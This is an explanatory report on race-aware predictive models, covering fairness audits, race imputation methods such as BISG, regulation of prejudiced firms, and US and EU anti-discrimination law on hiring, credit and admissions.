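Training a model to avoid the subject of race may backfire. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the language model Llama 3 before and after the training that makes such models safer and more helpful. Afterwards, the model was 52.2% less likely to interpret "black" and "white" as races when the context was ambiguous, and it produced more stereotyped associations. The paper proposes making the model more aware of race so that it can recognise and suppress stereotypes.

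An audit should therefore test indirect clues as well as explicit labels. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) does this for advice on pain treatment, and compares each difference between groups with how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. Without that comparison, an auditor could mistake random variation for bias.

None of these experiments shows whether a language model predicts better when given a person's race, because they compare the model's answers with each other and not with real outcomes. A lender with repayment records could find out by having the model score past applicants with and without their race, then checking both sets of scores against who repaid.

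## Auditing users who may not share the goal of fairness

The case for including race in a model assumes that its users want fair results, but a prejudiced firm could use race, or inputs correlated with it, to exclude a racial group. Even a well-meaning organisation may pass its scores to a judge or loan officer who has mistaken beliefs about race. Outside auditors checking for either problem often have no data on people's race.

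### Regulating a firm that may discriminate

In the second half of the paper that introduced their welfare model, Rambachan and colleagues take up the first problem. They imagine a market of firms that each select people from a pool of applicants. Some firms care only about how well the people they select will do. Others are prejudiced, and value a success by a member of the disadvantaged group less than anyone else's. A regulator can decide only which facts about applicants the firms may use. She doesn't know which firms are prejudiced or which facts predict success at each firm.

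Suppose a firm gives applicants a skills test. Whatever their race or postcode, 80% of those who pass would succeed in the job, as would 60% of those who fail. The firm is prejudiced and values a minority worker's success half as much as anyone else's. If it is allowed to use race, it values a minority applicant who passed at 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, which is less than the 0.60 it gives a majority applicant who failed.

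Banning race alone may not help much, because the firm can use postcode to guess it. Suppose postcode does not predict success, but minorities make up 90% of applicants from the south of the city and 10% of those from the north. The firm's average weight on a success is then 0.55 for the south and 0.95 for the north. It values a southerner who passed at 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 and a northerner who failed at 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

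If the regulator bans postcode as well, the firm can use only the test. Say minority applicants make up 40% of those who pass and 60% of those who fail. The firm values those who pass at 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and those who fail at 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so it first takes those who passed, as an unprejudiced firm would. But at another firm postcode might predict success, perhaps because people with long commutes tend to quit. Each extra input the regulator allows may make unprejudiced firms more accurate, but it also gives prejudiced firms more ways to discriminate.

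Rambachan and colleagues call this the "flexibility tradeoff". They prove that if prejudice is strong enough to change how firms rank some applicants, some discrimination remains even under the best rules the regulator can set. Those rules resemble existing US law on disparate treatment and disparate impact.

### What disclosure changes

If the firms use algorithms and must disclose their training data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can learn from the data which inputs predict success at each firm. She can then allow postcode at one firm and ban it at another. The best policy allows every predictive input other than race, and discrimination falls to zero, meaning that every prejudiced firm makes the same choices as an unprejudiced firm in its position. Disclosing the decision rule alone is not enough, because a regulator who sees that a firm uses postcode still doesn't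 know why.

Rambachan and colleagues find that the best policy still bans firms from using race in their decision rules. They therefore recommend that a planner who shares society's goals use race, but that the firms she regulates do not. The ban does not make predictions less accurate in their model, because they assume that people with the same characteristics do equally well on average, whatever their group.

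This assumption is the most doubtful, and it did not hold for the borrowers in the loan audit or the students in the college exercise. When race carries information, banning it makes predictions worse, but allowing it lets a prejudiced firm hold one group to a harsher cutoff. A regulator who could see the whole process might allow race in the score and require a common cutoff. Rambachan and colleagues do not analyse that policy because the regulator in their model can only restrict inputs.

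They also assume that characteristics linked to success are more common in the advantaged group. If minority applicants made up 90% of those who passed the skills test and 10% of those who failed, the prejudiced firm would prefer those who failed, even if the test were its only input. Full disclosure would reveal this, but a regulator who could only ban inputs would have to ban the test to prevent it.

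Rambachan and colleagues also assume that the firm and the regulator agree on which outcome to predict. This is reasonable for loan repayment but not for the health algorithm that predicted costs, which would have passed an audit of how well it predicted them. They acknowledge this problem and leave it to future research. They also set aside firms that discriminate because of mistaken beliefs, and assume that an audit reveals the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, without the noise of a small sample.

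In their 2019 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues say that disclosure would require firms to store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and let others examine and experiment with it. Reading the code is not enough, because nobody can generally tell what a program will do without running it. An auditor could change one fact in an application and see how the score changes, and could also trace a gap between groups to the choice of outcome, the inputs, the training or a real difference between the applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect. If good rules were in place, they would consider allowing the algorithm to use race, which goes further than the policy in the formal model.

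### When the regulator sees only a summary

A credit model may have too many parameters for anyone to understand, and its owner may want to keep it secret. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) studies a regulator who sees only a simple description of the model, such as how its scores vary with a few important inputs. She can require a model simple enough to understand completely, or allow a complex one and restrict what its description may show.

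They tried both approaches on credit-bureau data, with a lender whose model used more than 500 inputs and was trained on over 200,000 borrowers. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Requiring a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse. Allowing a complex model but restricting a general-purpose description of its average behaviour cut the gap to 0.9 points. Restricting a description built around the inputs most related to group differences cut the gap almost to zero, and the model still predicted well.

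This regulator wants a smaller gap for its own sake, whereas the regulator in the earlier model wants only to stop prejudice. The experiment is good evidence that a partial audit can control a disparity, but it does not show whether such an audit can distinguish a prejudiced lender from one whose inputs actually predict default.

### The person who reads the score

In many settings, a person sees the model's score and then makes the decision. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, ask what happens if that person overestimates the difference between two groups.

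Suppose a loan officer believes that, among applicants with otherwise identical files, those in group B default 10 percentage points more often than those in group A. The true gap is 2 points. A blind score tells the officer the average default rate for such files but nothing about the gap, so the officer goes on rating group B 10 points riskier. A score that uses group membership does provide evidence about the gap. If the officer gives that evidence three times as much weight as their prior belief, the gap in their judgements becomes

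¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4 points.

The gap moves closer to 2 points as the score draws on more data. If the lender applied the scores automatically, the gap would be zero with the blind score and 2 points with the aware one. Hiding group membership therefore narrows the gap when the lender applies the scores automatically but widens it when this officer decides. Gillis and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the aware score also makes the officer's judgements more accurate.

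The result depends on what the officer wrongly believes. An officer who wrongly believed that the groups were equally risky would learn about the 2-point gap from the aware score and start to treat them differently. The result also requires that the officer wants to be accurate and is willing to learn. Gillis and colleagues leave out people who dislike a group or hold beliefs that no data could change, and they assume that the training data are unbiased.

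They also ran an experiment on gender with 1,241 people recruited online, who made 14,248 guesses about how well others had done on a maths test. For each test-taker, participants saw age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. Some saw an average for men and women together, and others saw one for the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better than men on the test. In results weighted to match the original test-takers, participants who saw the combined average guessed that women had done worse, while those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

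The preliminary results do not quite fit the theory, however. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw the combined average already rated them about the same. Separate averages raised the ratings of women, which made the guesses more accurate but increased the difference between men and women. The participants seem to have misunderstood how education relates to maths scores for each gender, rather than simply thinking less of women. The experiment modestly supports the idea that a blind score can leave a mistaken belief in place, but it does not show whether judges or loan officers would respond to race in the same way.

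Judges do depart from the scores they see. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that, in Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, judges changed their sentences when they first received a risk tool but relied on it less over time. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, departures related to age, marital status and employment tended towards leniency, but Black defendants got longer sentences. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a study in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention. However, *Man and machine* also cites a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of such effects, though that review reported a shortage of good studies.

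An audit that examines only the scores would miss what users do with them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a person overrides an algorithm, an auditor can at least see the override. An organisation should therefore record each score alongside the final decision, and compare how often, and in which direction, people override scores in each group.

### Estimating race for an audit

Such comparisons need data on race, which many organisations do not have. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France, like many other European countries, does not collect racial statistics. In the US, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) instead, which estimates race from surnames and addresses. US authorities relied on this kind of estimate in 2013, when they ordered Ally, a car lender, to pay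 $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing. Republican staff of a congressional committee later called the method "junk science".

BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a surname are Black and 40% are white, and the share of the country's Black population living in an area is four times the share of its white population living there. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for Black and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for white, so a resident with that surname has a 2.4/2.8 = 86% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each race, which is not quite true because relatives often live near one another.

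*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tests a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The version was right about 86% of the people it labelled white and 74% of those it labelled Black, but it labelled 32% of all Black voters as white.

The researchers then gave each voter the average car insurance premium for their postcode, age and gender, and measured how much more each group paid per month than white voters:

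| Group | Reported race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Putting people in the wrong groups makes the groups look more alike, which by itself shrinks every estimated gap. But the method is also more likely to label people as Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher, so it sorts people partly by premium, which widens the gap. For Black voters the widening outweighs the shrinking, and the estimated gap is 29% too large. Insurance is a hard case for the method because these premiums varied only with postcode, age and gender.

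An auditor can avoid labels by keeping the probabilities. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that does this so that it never assigns an individual to a race. The usual way to use the probabilities, however, has an error of its own. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white ones. Half the applicants have a surname that is 80% Black, and the other half have one that is 20% Black. The lender approves 64% of the first half and 76% of the second. If the auditor counts each person in the first half as 0.8 of a Black applicant and each person in the second as 0.2, the estimated approval rates are

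Black: 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 76% = 66.4%,

white: 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 76% = 73.6%.

The gap appears to be 7.2 points when it is really 20. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, recommend regressing approvals on the probabilities instead. Here the approval rate falls by 12 points as the probability of being Black rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which implies the correct gap of 20 points between probabilities of 0 and 1.

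The researchers tested this on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The data record applicants' race but not their names, so the researchers generated random surnames to match. The true approval rate for Black applicants was 86.9% of the white rate. The usual method made the two rates look too similar, and its estimates of this ratio were typically off by 10.6 percentage points. Regression, combined with an adjustment for applicants' incomes, reduced the error to 2.2 points. The adjustment was included because people who apply for mortgages are richer than the census population that BISG relies on.

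The regression works only if surname and area are related to approval solely through race. The generated surnames met this condition by design, but real ones may not. If a lender treats some areas differently regardless of the applicant's race, the regression gives wrong estimates. In one simulation, a large enough effect of this kind made it less accurate than the usual method. Fisher and colleagues suggest using surnames alone in such cases, though this gives noisier estimates.

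Surnames can also mislead, because many women take their husband's. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six southern states and found that estimates of race from names and addresses were right for 55% of Asian women and 65% of Asian men, and for 79% of Hispanic women and 86% of Hispanic men. In North Carolina, they were right for only 11% of Hispanic women who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one. Using the women's earlier surnames raised this to 51%.

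These women also differ politically from other women of their race, so corrections that assume surnames are unrelated to the outcome do not remove the error. One such method nearly doubled the apparent gap in party support between Asian men and women. A lending audit would have the same problem if women who marry outside their group also have different incomes or credit histories. A formula in the paper suggests that the error in a group's overall rate is often small. Women who share a surname with a partner of another race make up 13% of Asian women in the data. The estimates might give them an average probability of 15% of being Asian, compared with 60% for other Asian women. If the lender approved them 10 percentage points more often than the others, the estimated approval rate for Asian women would be about 1 point too low. An error of that size matters little when the gap between groups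 is 20 points, but it could decide whether a gap of 2 points looks real. Dasanaike finds that recovering maiden names, or ignoring a surname that a woman shares with her partner, removes much of the bias.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points to an alternative the UK government has explored, in which a trusted third party holds people's reported race and runs the comparisons without passing it to the firm. This would give the auditor accurate data while keeping it from a firm that wanted to discriminate.

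## Whether using race in a model is unlawful discrimination

In the US, whether a model may use race depends on who is making the decision and at what stage race is used. Organisations may nearly always compare their results by race, but they may almost never set different cutoffs for different races. Lenders may not give a model each applicant's race, and employers probably may not either. The law is unsettled on using race only to train a model. American employers, lenders and colleges therefore mostly cannot follow the 2018 advice of Kleinberg and colleagues to combine race-aware scores with separate cutoffs.

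Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company had required a high-school education or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had little to do with job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

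The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes the three steps of a disparate-impact claim in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

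The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B govern credit. Public bodies must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. A disparate impact alone does not violate that guarantee, but courts apply *strict scrutiny* when a public body classifies people by race. The body must then prove that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few classifications pass this test. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies the same standard to private organisations that take federal money, including most universities.

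### Race in an audit

Comparing results by race does not treat anyone differently, and US law has often encouraged or required it. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which employers should track hiring by race and sex. Under the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the rate for Black applicants is 75% of the rate for white applicants, so the employer should be ready to show that its method predicts performance.

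Federal support for this kind of record-keeping is now inconsistent. In June 2026 the government renewed its approval of the guidelines' data collection until June 2029, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). A month later, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2026), which enforces Title VII, proposed to stop requiring employers to report the racial make-up of their workforces. Employers could still audit themselves, but the commission would have less data to check them with.

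Except when taking mortgage applications, lenders generally cannot ask applicants about race, though Regulation B makes an exception for tests of their own compliance.

The legal risk begins when an organisation acts on what an audit finds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven tested firefighters for promotion, saw that white candidates did better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. An employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and New Haven did not. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

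An employer should therefore compare the results of possible models by race before it scores any applicants. An employer that switches models after scoring applicants because it dislikes the racial result is in much the same position as New Haven. Retraining a model for next year's applicants is closer to designing a test, since those applicants have no scores to lose.

### Race in training

Pope and Sydnor's averaging method uses race in training but gives two applicants with identical files the same score, so it is hard to say that the model treats either of them worse. Yang and Dobbie argue that the Constitution does not forbid all such uses of race, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

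The developer's motive may matter as much as the method. A developer who uses race in training to keep the model from using postcode as a proxy for it is correcting an error, while one who adds a penalty to close the gap between groups is changing the model to change the racial result. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case, so its view is not settled law, but a developer who uses a penalty will probably still face the argument.

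Regulation B forbids lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless an exception applies. It is unclear whether this covers using race to fit a model to past loans, before the new applicant has applied, so a cautious lender would assume that it does.

### Race in prediction

Accuracy is a weak legal defence for a race-aware score. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The prediction was correct for women as a group, but the Supreme Court found that the practice violated Title VII because the statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. A model that lowers somebody's score because of how others of the same race have performed is open to the same objection. Title VII lets employers use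 sex, religion or national origin where it is a genuine qualification for a job, but this exception never covers race.

A 1991 amendment to Title VII is even stricter about tests. It forbids employers to adjust scores on "employment related tests" by race, use different cutoffs for different races, or otherwise alter the results by race. Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, gives the example of a city that promotes firefighters based on a written exam and a field test. The exam predicts success well only for white candidates, and the field test does so only for other candidates. The city therefore wants to weight the exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else.

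Suppose two candidates both score 80 on the exam and 60 in the field. The white candidate gets 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75, and the other gets 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65. Bent concludes that weighting scores differently by race would violate Title VII, however good the city's evidence. These different weights are a slope difference, so in hiring the law forbids using race in the case where the statistical argument for it is strongest.

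Bent also asks whether a machine-learning model counts as an employment-related test. A program that marks an online assessment very likely does. One that ranks CVs might not, but the general ban on disparate treatment would still apply to it.

Credit law deals with this question more directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender use an applicant's age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that age does not count against people aged 62 or over, but it contains no such permission for race. Congress therefore considered when a credit score could use protected attributes, and allowed only some of them.

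The Supreme Court has been especially hostile to predictions from race in criminal justice. *Buck v. Davis* (2017) concerned a Texas murder trial in which the defendant's own lawyer called a psychologist who testified that the defendant was statistically more likely to be dangerous because he was Black. The Court found the lawyer incompetent and said that a state could not constitutionally make such an argument. A risk score that uses race relies on the same inference, though in combination with others. Courts review the use of sex less strictly, so Wisconsin's separate tools for men and women are easier to defend.

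### Race in the cutoff

The 1991 amendment was a response to the General Aptitude Test Battery, a federal test that state employment offices used to refer people to employers. Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so in the 1980s many offices reported each person's percentile rank within their own group, which was called race-norming. Suppose a raw score is higher than the scores of 80% of Black applicants but only 50% of white applicants. An employer would see an 80 for a Black applicant with that score and a 50 for a white applicant. An employer who picks everyone above 70 selects the top 30% of each group and so uses a different raw-score cutoff for each, perhaps without knowing it.

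A committee of the National Academy of Sciences examined the practice in 1989 and supported a form of adjustment, although it found that the test did not underpredict Black workers' performance. The committee reasoned that because the test predicted performance only modestly, it would screen out many people who could do the job well, including a larger share of capable Black applicants than of capable white ones. Congress banned the practice in 1991, so the part of the 2018 proposal that deals with equity is unlawful for employment tests.

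The ban also covers sex, but courts have been more flexible about physical tests. Bent cites a case in which a court allowed a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because it found the two standards equally demanding.

In lending, setting separate cutoffs by race is disparate treatment, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act exempts special-purpose programmes for groups that lack access to loans. A lender that wants to rely on this exemption should check the new Regulation B first, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2025 proposal would have stopped for-profit lenders from defining such programmes by race.

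For colleges, the decisive case is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), or SFFA. The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by considering applicants' race. It objected that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure, that race counted against some applicants, that the universities relied on stereotypes, and that their programmes had no end point. It also found racial categories such as "Asian" arbitrary and too broad.

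| Use of race | Hiring | Credit | Public bodies and federally funded colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Lawful | Lawful, but lenders often cannot ask applicants' race | Lawful |
| Training only | Unsettled | Unsettled, and risky | Unsettled |
| Prediction | Probably unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful unless it passes strict scrutiny |
| Separate cutoffs | Unlawful for tests, and probably otherwise | Unlawful outside special-purpose programmes | Unlawful unless it passes strict scrutiny |

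### Four defences of race-aware design

Legal scholars were looking for ways to defend race-aware design before SFFA, and the decision affects their proposals differently.

Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many ways of taking race into account when building a model are not discrimination, and so need no justification as affirmative action. Examples include repairing unrepresentative data and redefining the outcome. Kim points out that US law does not forbid all awareness of race. Police circulate descriptions of suspects that mention it, and courts have let employers try to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. Building a model also involves many choices, and several models may predict equally well while ranking individuals differently. A white applicant who does worse under the model the developer picks therefore cannot claim to have been entitled to one of the others.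 Kim accepts that other strategies are probably unlawful, and considers the law unclear on some uses of race when the model makes predictions.

This argument holds up best after SFFA, because the decision concerned universities that weighed individual applicants' race. For example, the owner of the hospital algorithm could justify switching its target from cost to illness by saying that the programme was meant to address illness. The argument is weaker for a developer who picks one of several equally accurate models purely because of its racial results.

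Bent concludes that the law leaves employers some room to defend race-aware models as voluntary affirmative action. The Supreme Court allowed voluntary affirmative action plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), if they addressed a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs and did not unduly harm other workers.

Employers now have less legal room for voluntary affirmative action. In mid-2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on the practice. Employers who followed the guidelines could plead good-faith reliance on them, but DirectEmployers explains that this defense does not cover actions taken after the rescission. *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (J. J. Keller, 2026) notes that *Weber* and *Johnson* still stand. But the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that newer decisions, including SFFA, may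 have fatally undermined them, so an employer who relies on them now risks the current Supreme Court overruling them.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), expected university cases to be a poor basis for fairness methods and turned to government contracting cases, where courts have let public bodies use explicit, numerical racial remedies for discrimination that those bodies took part in. Suppose a city's risk scores for Black residents are 10 points too high, and there is good evidence that its own police caused 4 of those points. Under this argument, the city could correct those 4 points but not the 6 that came from elsewhere.

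This basis survives SFFA, which still allows racial classifications that remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. Such discrimination is hard to prove, because a city cannot tell from arrest records alone how much of a gap comes from the police. The city would also have to admit to unlawful discrimination, or at least produce strong evidence of it, before it could adjust anything.

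In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman distinguishes using race to make a prediction from using it to decide what happens to someone. If an input predicts the outcome differently in different groups, a model can use race to decide how much weight to give that input, and then everyone faces the same cutoff. Hellman argues that the law does not always forbid this. Her argument is the closest of the four to Kleinberg and colleagues' case for race-aware prediction.

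SFFA helps Hellman in one respect, because the Court complained that it could not measure Harvard's goals, and whether a score predicts default is measurable. But predictive accuracy would also have to count as a compelling interest, and the Court has recognised very few of those. When places are limited, a race-aware score also makes race count against someone, which the Court condemned in SFFA. *Manhart* creates the same problem in employment. Hellman's distinction is statistically clear, but a developer should not rely on it in hiring, credit or admissions unless a court adopts it.

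### The federal retreat from disparate impact

A race-blind model may still have a disparate impact, and until recently federal agencies would pursue such cases. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules that December. The Education Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the health department have also backed away from disparate-impact liability, and so has the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in its disputed credit rule.

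The most detailed attack is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026. It argues that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because fear of liability pushes employers to hire by race. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and it makes each step of a claim harder for workers:

- An employer need show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related.
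- The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The worker must also prove that an alternative would work equally well, counting its cost. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

Almost any working model would pass the business-purpose test, since models are built to predict something useful. Bent cites scholars who had already worried that predictive algorithms would too easily satisfy the older, stricter test.

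The opinion relies partly on Heriot (2020), *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*. Heriot argues that almost every real job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. If so, nearly every employer needs a justification, and one that cannot afford a proper study of whether its test predicts performance may find it easier to balance its hiring by race. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 items that the Uniform Guidelines call essential in documenting such a study.

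Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, gives the opposing view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that the test under disparate-impact law is whether a tool measures what the job requires. This is a good reason to want the law for software in particular, because a model has no motives for a plaintiff to prove.

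Agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records. The commission also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has sent its proposal to the White House for review.

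Title VII remains in force. Crowell & Moring point out that the opinion lacks the force of law, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private and state-law claims survive. Massachusetts, for example, pursued a case against the student lender Earnest. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court read in 2015 to cover disparate impact. An employer or lender that stopped checking its models because federal agencies had lost interest in disparate impact could still lose a lawsuit.

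### What happens to the search for fairer models

Disparate-impact law gives organisations a reason to look for less discriminatory alternatives. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for jobs, and an employer has two race-blind models that each pick 1,000 applicants for interview. The models lead to equally good hires at the same cost.

| | White applicants picked | Black applicants picked | Black rate as a share of white rate |
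|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 400 | 67% |
| Model B | 540 | 460 | 85% |

On the traditional reading of Title VII, an employer that knows about model B and insists on model A risks liability, because model A fails the four-fifths rule and the employer is refusing an alternative that works as well. Employers therefore have a reason to look for model B themselves, before a rejected applicant's lawyer finds it.

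The Office of Legal Counsel's reading weakens that incentive. The applicant has to prove that model B is equally effective, and two models are rarely similar enough to put this beyond dispute. The applicant also needs the employer's data to build model B. An employer that never looks for an alternative model will have none on file that it could refuse to adopt.

Comparing the models' results by race may even expose the employer to liability. If the employer chooses model B because of its racial results, 60 fewer white applicants get interviews, and some of them could claim that the employer set out to reduce their numbers. *Ricci* offers a defence to employers with strong evidence that they would otherwise face disparate-impact liability. But as that liability shrinks, employers can have such evidence in fewer cases. Weakening disparate-impact law therefore leaves employers under less legal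 pressure to reduce a disparity and with less protection if they try.

The worry about hidden quotas is weaker here than for hiring in general, because the employer loses no performance by choosing model B. An employer that accepted worse hires to reach a racial target would be much closer to what the Office of Legal Counsel fears.

Disparate treatment is still banned, so a lender may not use race to correct its model's errors, and federal regulators no longer ask what harm the race-blind model does. This is nearly the opposite of what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted from their disclosure proposal.

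### The school case before the Supreme Court

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could settle whether a race-neutral rule is lawful when it is meant to change racial outcomes. Balingit (2026) describes the dispute in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. Four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, admit pupils by lottery. Pupils qualify for the lottery through standardized tests, and those from richer schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. A parents' group says the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans.

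Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not under-represented relative to their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group must show that kind of disproportionate harm when it claims that a neutral policy targeted it.

Whether a model harms a group depends on the baseline. In the hiring example, white applicants make up half the pool and get 54% of the interviews under model B. They suffer no harm if the baseline is their share of the pool, but they lose 60 interviews if it is the previous model. If the Court adopts the second baseline, its decision will undermine Kim's argument that no model is the correct starting point, at least where an organisation replaces a model already in use.

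Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split* notes that the justices had turned away two similar cases since SFFA. Their decision could reach beyond schools, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says it could affect employment law. But the justices may rule narrowly, since the immediate question is only whether the parents have enough evidence to continue. Until they rule, a developer who chooses among models partly for their racial results should record the other reasons, such as accuracy, cost and a better measure of the outcome.

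### Europe

European law restricts the use of racial data more than American law does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. A European company may therefore be unable to run even the audit that US law allows. Sex is not on the regulation's list of sensitive data, so checking a model for differences between men and women is much easier.

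EU discrimination law resembles American law. An organisation can justify a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination has very few defences, and accuracy is not generally one of them. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference.

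The EU's AI Act partly addresses the shortage of data. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that it could not do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

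This permission covers audits and some uses of race in training. It does not seem to let a provider feed each new applicant's ethnicity into a model, because the purpose would then be to score the applicant. The EU therefore distinguishes, roughly as Kim does, between using race to design a model and using it to judge a person, but it puts part of that distinction in a statute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A provider would need to check which version is in force before collecting any data.

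## Objections of principle and the replies to them

Using race in a predictive model can be lawful but still morally wrong. Some critics think that sorting people by race wrongs them whatever the results, and others doubt that the decision-maker is pursuing the right results. Some of these objections also apply to race-blind models.

### Judging people as individuals

A court that uses race to predict reoffending might jail a Black defendant before trial partly because other Black defendants with similar records reoffended. If this defendant would not have reoffended, the court has imposed a serious penalty because of what strangers did. The *Manhart* decision on women's pensions rests on a similar idea.

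The objection that people should not be judged by the record of similar people applies to every input, not only race. A score for someone with three prior arrests is an average of outcomes for other people with three prior arrests. A judge who ignores the score and talks to the defendant still relies on what earlier defendants went on to do. Anyone who accepted the objection would have to give up prediction altogether.

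Race-blind models also use group statistics, but they pool the groups. In the first college example, the blind model scored minority applicants mostly by how majority students with the same file had done. This method in effect relies on an assumption about groups, that the same file predicts the same performance in both, and in that example the assumption was false.

One objection is that race is special because nobody chooses it, but nobody chooses their age or a family history of cancer either, and few people mind when a doctor uses those. A more convincing version is that a decision-maker should make a reasonable attempt to learn the facts about a person before falling back on race. In the example where the college didn't read essays, minority applicants who wrote strong ones can fairly complain that it could have read them, but a patient whose future cancer nobody can yet detect can't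 make a similar complaint.

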